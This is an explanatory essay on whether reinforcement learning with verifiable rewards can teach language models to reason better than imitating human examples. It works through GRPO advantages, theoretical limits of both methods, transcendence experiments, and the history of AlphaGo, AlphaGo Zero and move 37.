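# Can reinforcement learning teach language models to reason better than human examples do?

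## Two ways to train reasoning: copying examples and rewarding right answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train these models to reason, especially in mathematics and programming, in two main ways. In imitation, the model learns to give high probability to text that someone else produced, such as a worked solution from a textbook. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some researchers think reinforcement learning can find better ways of reasoning than any that people have written down.

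A small problem from Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20, is enough to show the difference. His worked solution lists the eight primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), adds them from left to right and gets 77.

To train by imitation, a developer gives the model the question and this demonstration, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that each token of the demonstration becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Suppose the model had tended to pair numbers that make round sums: 3 + 17, 7 + 13, 11 + 19, then 2 + 5. That route also reaches 77, but training makes it less probable because it isn't in the demonstration.

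To train by reward, the developer needs only the correct answer, 77. The model writes several solutions, and a short program extracts the final answer from each and returns 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. A correct solution scores 1 whether it adds the primes from left to right or in pairs. A solution that counts 1 as a prime gets 78 and scores 0. Because the program checks only the final answer, a solution that leaves out the 2 but reaches 77 through an addition error also scores 1. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they call the text before the answer a chain of thought.

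### The two objectives

Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for a solution of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, meaning the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to its possible next tokens. Imitation minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y$ comes from the demonstrator. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the pressure falls mostly on the places where the demonstrator did something the model did not expect. Reinforcement learning maximises

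$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)],$$

the average reward $R$ over solutions that the model itself samples. With a reward of 1 or 0, $J$ is simply the model's chance of getting the question right.

The two methods are similar enough that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes both as one formula. Each trains the model to increase the log probability of a solution's tokens, multiplied by a weight. In imitation, the solutions come from a fixed collection and the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the solutions, and the weight depends on the score and can be negative.

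Copying examples gives a model far more information per token than rewarding right answers does. A demonstration sets a target at every token, and Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token of ordinary text provides about 3 bits for most of a model's early training. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 in 100, it provides about 0.08 bits, and a single attempt at a hard problem may take 10,000 tokens or more. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates the total for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reward with no worked solutions to copy at that stage. It counts 5.3 million attempts and therefore 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

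Many of the bits in a demonstration record its wording and the order of its steps, which don't affect whether the answer is right. Such counts are therefore not enough to show that reward can only bring out behaviour the model already had, a conclusion that some people draw from them, according to the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that reward is a sparse but clean signal. They tested this idea by letting training change only a handful of numbers in a model with seven billion parameters. With 13 adjustable numbers, reward training raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%, while imitation raised it to 83%.

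A training signal that carries little information can evidently improve a model a lot. But 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, can hardly store a new method of solving word problems, so most of the skill must have been in the model beforehand. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that this family of models was trained on similar problems earlier. Bit counts give an upper limit on how much information reward can add per attempt, but they don't measure how useful that information is, as Oxford AIGI itself cautions.

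### The usual pipeline

Almost every language model that learns from reward has learned from imitation first. The usual order has three stages.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which means it learns by imitating what people have written. Researchers call the result a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek's reasoning models, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same loss to a much smaller set of chosen demonstrations, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) follows.

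Training happens in this order because reward can strengthen a right answer only after the model has produced one. Lambert notes that reward training for reasoning seems to have become workable only with leading models from about 2024, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before this training can work.

Developers often repeat the cycle of fine-tuning on examples and training by reward. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning and then trained by reward. It fine-tuned again, partly on selected outputs of the model itself, and finished with a second round of reward training, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped SFT but was still pretrained. According to the supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the pretraining text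 contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many traces of reasoning, along with web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers credit that exposure for the base model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reward could then select.

### One update, step by step

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO grades each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same question.

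Say the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing these by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8$ or about 0.433, gives the advantages, +1.73 and −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) cautions that advantages depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Here, the variant that divides by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.

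The algorithm then assigns each attempt's advantage to every token in it. Tokens in a right attempt become more probable and tokens in a wrong attempt less probable, within limits on how far a single step may change the policy. This is crude, because if the model followed a dead end in a right attempt, noticed and recovered, the update strengthens the dead end along with the recovery. It takes many attempts for the updates to distinguish the parts that help from those that merely appeared alongside them.

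The size of the push depends on how many attempts succeed. The values below follow from a formula for right-or-wrong rewards derived in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
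| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A lone success gets the largest push, which is how a method the model rarely finds can become one it uses often. When all eight attempts fail, as in the top row, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero) and the model learns nothing from the question.

A group of attempts often gives no signal because all the attempts fail or all succeed. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight contains no success about two times in three. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems for which another team had recorded the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. The model had failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4% of the problems.

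Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous, with every attempt right or every attempt wrong. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question for R1 and 64 in its earlier work. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the discarded attempts still use computing time. Discarding groups also doesn't help with the hardest problems, which are the most likely to be dropped, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this may hold a model back at the edge of its ability. A demonstration gives a signal even on a problem the model has never solved, whereas reward gives none until the model first succeeds, which may take practice on other problems.

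### The argument for reward

DeepSeek's researchers put the case against relying on human examples most directly. In *DeepSeek-R1* they argue that copying human reasoning caps a model at the level of its examples and keeps it from exploring routes that no person would take. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Human-written solutions usually leave out the checking, the false starts and the backtracking that went into finding them.
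2. Even a full record of human thinking might not suit a language model, which may need different steps from the ones a person needs.
3. An outcome reward depends on the answer and not on the method, so training strengthens whatever method reaches right answers more often.
4. Training by outcome reward can therefore arrive at better methods than the demonstrations contain.

The usual precedent is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and went on to beat the best human players.

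A model that copies published solutions learns to write down a finished proof without learning how to look for one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to show that, from some starting position, the line uses every point as a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes only a few sentences, but it starts by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half, and nothing in the question suggests doing that. Only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools that lead nowhere, and those who succeeded did so by experimenting with the geometry. Published solutions include almost none of this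 work.

Xiang and colleagues also note that the premise fails in school algebra, where the textbook steps are the ones people use to find the answer. The sum of primes is a problem of that kind. The premise is also about what people publish, not how they think, so a large collection of scratch work with the mistakes left in would weaken it considerably.

Premise 2 has less support. DeepSeek asserts in its supplement that human answers are not always the best targets for a model to learn from. This is plausible because a model does a limited amount of computation per token, so writing out steps that a person would skip gives it more computation before it answers. Experiments are needed to measure how much this matters.

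Premise 3 is true almost by definition, but it has a drawback. The reward also doesn't penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In practice, developers reward other things too. They rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between the required markers, and DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language.

Rewarding right answers can lead a model to better methods, but only if the model tries one at least occasionally, as the all-wrong group shows.

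### Three comparisons

"Better than human examples" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

The argument above is about how training by reward compares with training on human-written chains of thought. To test this cleanly, researchers can train two copies of the same model, one on human solutions and the other by reward, and compare their accuracy on new problems.

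Another comparison is with human performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero outscored the average human contestant on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but this does not show whether rewards teach reasoning better than human examples do. A model trained only by imitation might also beat the average contestant, and a model that gained a great deal from reward might still do worse than a good student.

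The last comparison is with what the base model could already produce. Researchers distinguish sharpening, which raises the probability of solutions the base model could already reach, from discovery, which reaches solutions it never or almost never produced. The standard method is to compare two success rates. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model gets right in a single attempt, usually averaged over several tries to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is right. If a model has a one-in-four chance on each problem in a set, its expected pass@1 is 25%, but its expected pass@8 is about 90%. Reward training that made success nearly certain on every problem would almost quadruple pass@1 but raise pass@8 only from about 90% to nearly 100%.

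DeepSeek saw something like this in its first experiments with GRPO. On two sets of mathematics problems, reward training raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer but did not raise pass@k. In *DeepSeekMath*, the researchers concluded that the gain seemed to come from the model more often giving right answers it could already produce, not from greater capability. They compared the reward-trained model with a fine-tuned model, not a base model, and trained only on questions from the fine-tuning data, with ordinary sampling. They suspected that this choice of questions and sampling method had limited what reward training could achieve.

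## What theory says each method can reach

Averaged over many demonstrations, the imitation loss equals a fixed amount set by how much the demonstrations vary, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrators'. Training can reduce only the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two sets of probabilities match. With enough data and a large enough network, the model therefore produces each solution as often as the demonstrators do, including the wrong ones. If 30% of the people who added up the primes below 20 counted 1 as a prime, a model that copies them perfectly answers 78 instead of 77 in 30% of its attempts.

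Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a perfect copy of several teachers cannot beat the best of them if all the teachers answer the same questions equally often. The copy learns the average of the teachers' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores. DeepSeek's researchers argued that imitation caps a model at the level of its examples. If anything, this result suggests a lower cap, since the copy only matches the teachers' average.

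### How a copy can beat its teachers

The proof also assumes that the model gives each answer with exactly the probability it has learned. Developers can change this by lowering a setting called the temperature, which shifts sampling towards the most probable tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding).

Suppose each teacher gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over ten wrong answers. At the normal temperature, a model that copies them perfectly is also right 40% of the time. At zero temperature it always gives the most likely answer, which is the right one, because each wrong answer has a probability of only 6%. This works like a vote among the teachers. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model outscores every teacher it learned from.

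The researchers tested the idea on chess by training small language models, with 50 million parameters each, to continue transcripts of human games from Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players below a rating limit and was not given the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, based on games against the chess program Stockfish. The model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed it. Lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions and little in most, which fits the idea that players blunder at different moments and the vote removes the blunders.

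Voting helps only when the teachers make different mistakes. In common positions, players' moves varied less in the data with the 1500 rating limit than in the data with lower limits. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the strongest model failed to improve on its teachers. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player with random errors added, but the difference between 1500 and 2000 players isn't just random errors. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

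A model trained by imitation can also outperform its sources in other ways. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied these by teaching GPT-2, an early language model, invented facts from simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, voting gave the model an accuracy above 80%. Voting fails when experts share the same misconceptions, but a model can still outperform all of them if each expert writes mostly about what they know. A model can also combine knowledge from different experts. If one expert knows which town a person comes from and another knows which country the town is in, the model may be able to name the person's country when neither expert could.

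So a model can sometimes outdo the people it copies. But voting favours whatever is common in the data. If a few people use an excellent method and most use a mediocre one, a model that copies them perfectly will rarely use the excellent method, and at zero temperature it may never use it.

### The best policy under reward

Reward training has an optimum that can also be worked out exactly. Many algorithms subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a single question, they maximise

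$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the new one and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence again. To find the best $\pi$, add a term $\lambda\,(1-\sum_y \pi(y))$, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

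Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The new probability of a solution is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

When the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of every right solution rises by the same factor. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.2 this factor is about 148, which raises a success rate of 1% to 60%, but a rate of one in a million only to about one in 6,700. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the starting model with all its wrong solutions removed.

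Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that, as a consequence, two equally correct solutions keep their old ratio. If the starting model wrote one of them ten times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too. A solution with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. This is the theoretical case for thinking that the starting model sets a limit and that reward training can only raise the probability of correct solutions the model could already produce.

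This is not a strict limit, because the last step of a language model's computation gives every token a probability above zero, so every text of finite length is possible, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*. They also prove that pass@k cannot fall at the exact optimum. If reward training lowers pass@k in practice, it must be because real training departs from the formula.

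Real training departs from the formula in several ways. Developers often leave out the penalty, which makes any policy that is always right optimal, even one that gives the same solution every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only limits this effect. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the formula a reasonable approximation, because training starts from $\pi_0$ and usually stops long before it converges.

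### The cost of finding a rare solution

In practice, reinforcement learning is limited by how many attempts can be sampled. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average for one success. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero had used all 5.3 million of its training attempts on one problem with a success rate of one in a billion, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of solving it even once.

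Such tiny probabilities arise easily because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. If a solution takes 20 choices and the model makes each one correctly a tenth of the time, it produces the whole solution with probability $10^{-20}$.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified language model. When the starting model has a reasonable chance α of answering correctly, the number of answers that training must check grows in proportion to 1/α. On questions where the starting model does no better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In the worst case, no algorithm that has only the starting model and a right-or-wrong score can do much better.

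Checking every step greatly reduces the worst-case number of checks. For an answer of 20 tokens with ten options for each, that number is on the order of $10^{20}$ if only the outcome is rewarded and 200 if each token is, leaving aside factors that the two cases share. But checking every step requires a reliable judge of unfinished solutions, which is much harder to build than a program that compares final answers.

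The theorem assumes that each question has only one correct response, token for token, and that training adjusts only the last layer of the network. Most mathematics problems have many correct solutions, so the chance of producing one is higher. The bound also applies to the worst case, whereas real problems often share steps.

### A rare method against a common one

Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem. It uses method A in 99% of its attempts and succeeds 60% of the time. It uses method B in the other 1% and succeeds 95% of the time. Its overall success rate is 60.4%.

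Training the model to imitate all of these attempts doesn't change how often it uses each method. Lowering the temperature until the model always chooses its most common method, A, slightly reduces its success rate, to 60%.

Retraining the model only on the attempts that succeeded raises B's share from 1% to 1.57%, because out of 10,000 attempts, A produces 5,940 successes and B produces 95. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of B against A by the ratio of their success rates, 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58.

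| Rounds of retraining | Share of attempts using B | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 60.4% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| 15 | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 99.0% | 94.7% |

Progress looks slow at first and then becomes fast, although the odds grow by the same factor each round. B reaches even odds after ten rounds. The reward does not need to distinguish B as the better method, because B's successes make up a larger share of the data each round.

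The table assumes enough attempts for B to appear in its expected proportion. At the start of training, a group of 16 attempts at one question contains B only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, an algorithm such as GRPO compares A only with A, so the comparison can't favour B.

If B starts at one in a million instead, by the same arithmetic it catches up with A after about 30 rounds, only three times as many. But the first few successes would be slow to appear. Only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts would contain B, and a round of 10,000 attempts would have a 1% chance of containing it. When no attempt uses B, the model retrains on A alone, which is more likely to lower B's share than to raise it.

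Repeated retraining in the example raises B's share further than the formula for the optimum does. The formula compares everything with the original model, and even with almost no penalty it raises B's share only to 1.57%, the same as a single round of retraining. Under the formula, the model can keep A's successes and drop A's failures, so it can improve without switching to B. In the example, the model can choose its method but not whether that method succeeds, so it improves only by switching to B. Each round also starts from the previous round's model instead of the original.

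Experiments give this assumption some support. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted models' solutions to arithmetic and mathematics problems by reasoning pattern. Reward training shifted the models towards the patterns with the highest success rates, while the success rate of a given pattern often changed little. They also prove that reward training can converge on the most successful pattern in a model that first picks a pattern and then an answer. Training converges quickly if the starting model is strong. If it is weak, convergence is slow, but fine-tuning on good examples beforehand can speed it up.

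### Learning parity from rare long solutions

A proof in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) involves the same growth in odds. The task is parity, in which the model sees a list of values, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. Networks have great difficulty learning to do this in a single step when the list is long, but they easily learn to do one multiplication at a time, writing down the running product.

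A fraction $p$ of the training examples are long and show every running product. The rest are short and give only the answer. A model that imitates this mixture learns the long examples quickly but can't learn the short ones. It writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, so it is right a fraction $(1+p)/2$ of the time.

With greedy decoding, the model does no better than chance unless $p$ exceeds 1/3. A long solution begins with the first value in the list, and that same token can also be a complete short answer. After writing it, the model can therefore either stop or continue. Continuing has probability $2p/(1+p)$, which is more than half only if $p$ is above 1/3.

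Retraining on correct outputs raises the share of long solutions. Long solutions are always right and short ones are right half the time, so the odds of a long solution double in each round. If 5% of the original examples have long solutions, that share passes 1/3 after four rounds, after which greedy decoding solves every case. In the experiments, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) still did no better than chance after about ten million examples of 50-value lists, a quarter of them with long solutions. A few rounds of reward training raised its accuracy to 100%, and its typical answer grew from one token to 50.

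The proof allows long solutions to be rare in the training data, but not exponentially rare in the length of the list. It covers a chain of simple linear predictors instead of a transformer, and it assumes a reward that checks every running product, although most of the experiments succeeded with a reward for the final answer alone. The most important limitation is that the training data already contain correct long solutions. Reinforcement learning here makes solutions like the best demonstrations common in the model's output, which imitation doesn't do, but the model still uses a method it learned from the demonstrations.

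In experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, Tsilivis and colleagues found hints that reward training can take a model beyond its fine-tuning examples. They first fine-tuned the model on the GSM8K word problems after deleting the worked solution from 95% of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model that had seen every worked solution. Reward training quickly raised its accuracy to that level and then above it, with solutions that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the later gains draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

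### Easy problems as a route to hard ones

The formula for the optimum treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one problem can raise its chance of solving another.

Suppose a problem takes 20 similar steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. It solves a three-step problem of the same kind once in eight attempts. If practice on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the 20-step problem 36% of the time, often enough to train on it without being shown a solution. This works only if the long problem consists of steps the model can learn from the short ones. If the long problem also needs an idea that never comes up in the short ones, the model remains as unlikely as before to come up with it.

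Demonstrations can also help a model reach its first successes. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) placed worked examples in half of the prompts at the start of reward training and phased them out by the end. In Q, a programming language that is rare in pretraining data, a model given ordinary reward training learned to write valid code but solved only 5.0% of the test problems. With the temporary examples added to training, the model solved 26.3% without seeing any examples during the test.

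*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one task, whether reward training works at all depends on easy cases. The model is given the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, along with a starting point on one of them, and must name the last point of that chain. It can write any number of intermediate points, and the reward depends only on its final answer. A case is easy if the starting point is near the end of its chain.

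If the training data include enough easy cases, the model learns to follow the chain one link at a time, and the training time needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. The model can then follow the chain from a starting point at any distance. If every training case starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes, even when training time is exponential in the chain's length. The reward alone doesn't require the step-by-step procedure, because a model that wandered back and forth along the correct chain for thousands of steps could also score almost perfectly.

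An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. When it starts far from the end of a chain, it almost always jumps at some stage, so it is right about half the time regardless of its other steps. Successes are therefore common, but the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good. When the model starts near the end, it often gets there without jumping, and correct answers do favour forward steps.

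The proof covers a network with one simplified layer, partly fixed in advance and trained with exact gradients (no sampling noise). It also assumes that the starting model already prefers stepping forwards to backwards. Training with reward turns this slight preference into a reliable procedure without any demonstration of it, which is more than the parity proof shows. However, the starting model could already take the individual steps.

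Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on systems of equations in which the value of one variable depends on others. On test problems at difficulty level 15, the model scored 52.9% after training only on problems of that level and 96.2% when easier problems were mixed in. Even a mixture that stopped at level 10 gave 91.6%. The theorem would also allow training on easy cases alone, but when the researchers trained language models only on very simple problems, the skill did not carry over to the hard ones.

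## Evidence from Go: what AlphaGo did and how far the analogy holds

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. But AlphaGo learned from human examples as well as from reward, and it also searched through possible future moves, so its value as a precedent for language models depends on how much each of these contributed to its wins.

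In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the one who controls more territory wins. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which makes roughly $10^{360}$ possible games. A program can't examine them all, so it has to ignore most moves and judge most positions without playing them out.

### The parts of AlphaGo

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy to imitate human players. They used about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, and each update raised the probability of the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, the policy's first choice matched the human move up to 57% of the time.

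A copy of this policy then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win scored +1 and a loss −1, and the score applied equally to every move. After a day of training and 1.28 million games, the self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2-dan amateur, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the policy didn't search.

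AlphaGo's own imitation policy won 55% of its games against Pachi, in a test that allowed Pachi 400,000 simulations per move. Popular accounts, such as Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), often compare the 85% with 11% for the imitation policy, but the 11% comes from an earlier imitation network. Self-play clearly helped, but the head-to-head result measures the gain better than either comparison with Pachi.

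This self-play stage is the part of AlphaGo that most resembles reward training for language models. It started from a policy trained by imitation, scored only the final result and gave every move the same credit. The resulting player was much better than the imitation policy but still lost 15% of its games to a program ranked 2-dan amateur, and AlphaGo needed more than this stage to beat professionals.

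The next part was a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions, because positions from the same game share one result. So the team had the self-play policy play 30 million more games and trained the value network on a single position from each.

Monte Carlo tree search combined these parts. For each move $a$ in a position, the search keeps the probability $P(a)$ from the policy, the number of times $N(a)$ it has tried the move, and the average score $Q(a)$ of the positions the move led to. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

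$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $c$ is a constant, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The value network scores that position. A fast, crude policy also plays the game out from there, and the search averages the two results. It then updates $Q$ and $N$ for every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

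Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing or replacing it and rating the resulting program. They used Elo ratings, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The full program, running on one machine, was rated 2,890. Removing the value network lowered the rating by 474 points, and replacing the imitation network with a much simpler policy lowered it by 813. The imitation network without search was rated 1,517, which is 1,373 points below the full program. With that gap, it would win about one game in 2,700 against the full program.

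The value network was the only part of the finished program that came from self-play, and the full program won 95% of its games against the version without it. But in 2015, more of AlphaGo's strength came from human examples and search than from reward.

### Where move 37 came from

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that the commentators thought no human would play. DeepMind's engineers later found that the imitation policy gave it a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game.

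Imitation alone would almost never have produced this move. Lowering the temperature helped the chess models of Zhang and colleagues, but it would not have helped here, because a lower temperature favours common moves.

The search chose it, and the formula above shows how it could. Suppose the policy gives some ordinary move a probability of 30%. Once the search has tried that move 2,999 times, its bonus (the second term) is no larger than the bonus of an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the ordinary move's average score is low, the search will then try the strange one. If the positions that follow look good, the strange move's $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning to it. A language model that samples from its policy has no such bonus. It would try the strange move about once in 10,000 attempts, however poorly the ordinary ones had scored.

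Reward influenced the move through the value network's scores for board positions. For the version that played Lee, DeepMind trained this network on games that the whole program, not just the policy, had played against itself, and repeated the process several times. The policy, trained on human games, gave Move 37 a very low probability, but the search explored it anyway and chose it using scores that depended heavily on self-play.

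AlphaGo's search used the imitation policy to suggest moves. The team found that this worked better than using the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy easily beat the imitation policy in direct play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. For judging positions, however, a value network based on the self-play policy did better than one based on the imitation policy.

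Training on reward had made the policy better at choosing one move but worse at suggesting alternatives. Similarly, in DeepSeek's first GRPO experiments, accuracy rose but pass@k did not.

A probability of 1 in 10,000 also measures only how unusual a move is. Lee found his most famous move of the match without a computer, in the one game he won, and SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* reports that AlphaGo gave it the same probability.

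### Training without human games

AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games. Its network started with random parameters, so it played at random at first. A single network output both the move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of the winner, and the system used search during training as well as in play.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had the program run 1,600 simulations before every move of every self-play game. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimised

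$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

where $z$ is the actual result, +1 or −1. The second term is the loss that language models use for imitation, with the search in place of the human demonstrator. If the network gave a move 5% and the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, training pushed the network towards 60%. The improved network then guided a better search, which gave better targets for the next round.

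AlphaGo Zero learned by imitating a stronger version of itself, which kept improving. The network also learned which positions were worth reaching from the results of the games, which served as its reward.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to none. It also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It learned about "ladders", chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

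DeepMind also trained a second network, with the same architecture as the self-play network, on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting moves in games between professionals, getting 54.3% right compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But when both used search to play, the self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The paper's main text has this the wrong way round, but its table is clear.)

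This test compares two whole training recipes, not just two sources of examples. The human collection held about 160,000 amateur games when the team used it for AlphaGo, and AlphaGo Zero had about thirty times as many. To stop the human-trained network from memorising game results, the team also gave its prediction of the winner only 1% of the usual weight in the training loss. This may have made the network worse at judging positions, which its search relied on. A bigger and better human collection would probably have narrowed the gap. But a program can keep generating games by playing itself for as long as it has computing time, while nobody can produce another five million professional games on demand.

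A third program, AlphaGo Master, used almost the same training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human examples evidently didn't limit it to human level. This is encouraging for language models, which all start that way. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but we can't tell from this how much starting from human games weakened Master, because Master also used some hand-designed inputs that Zero didn't.

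| Player | Searches during play? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's imitation policy | no | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
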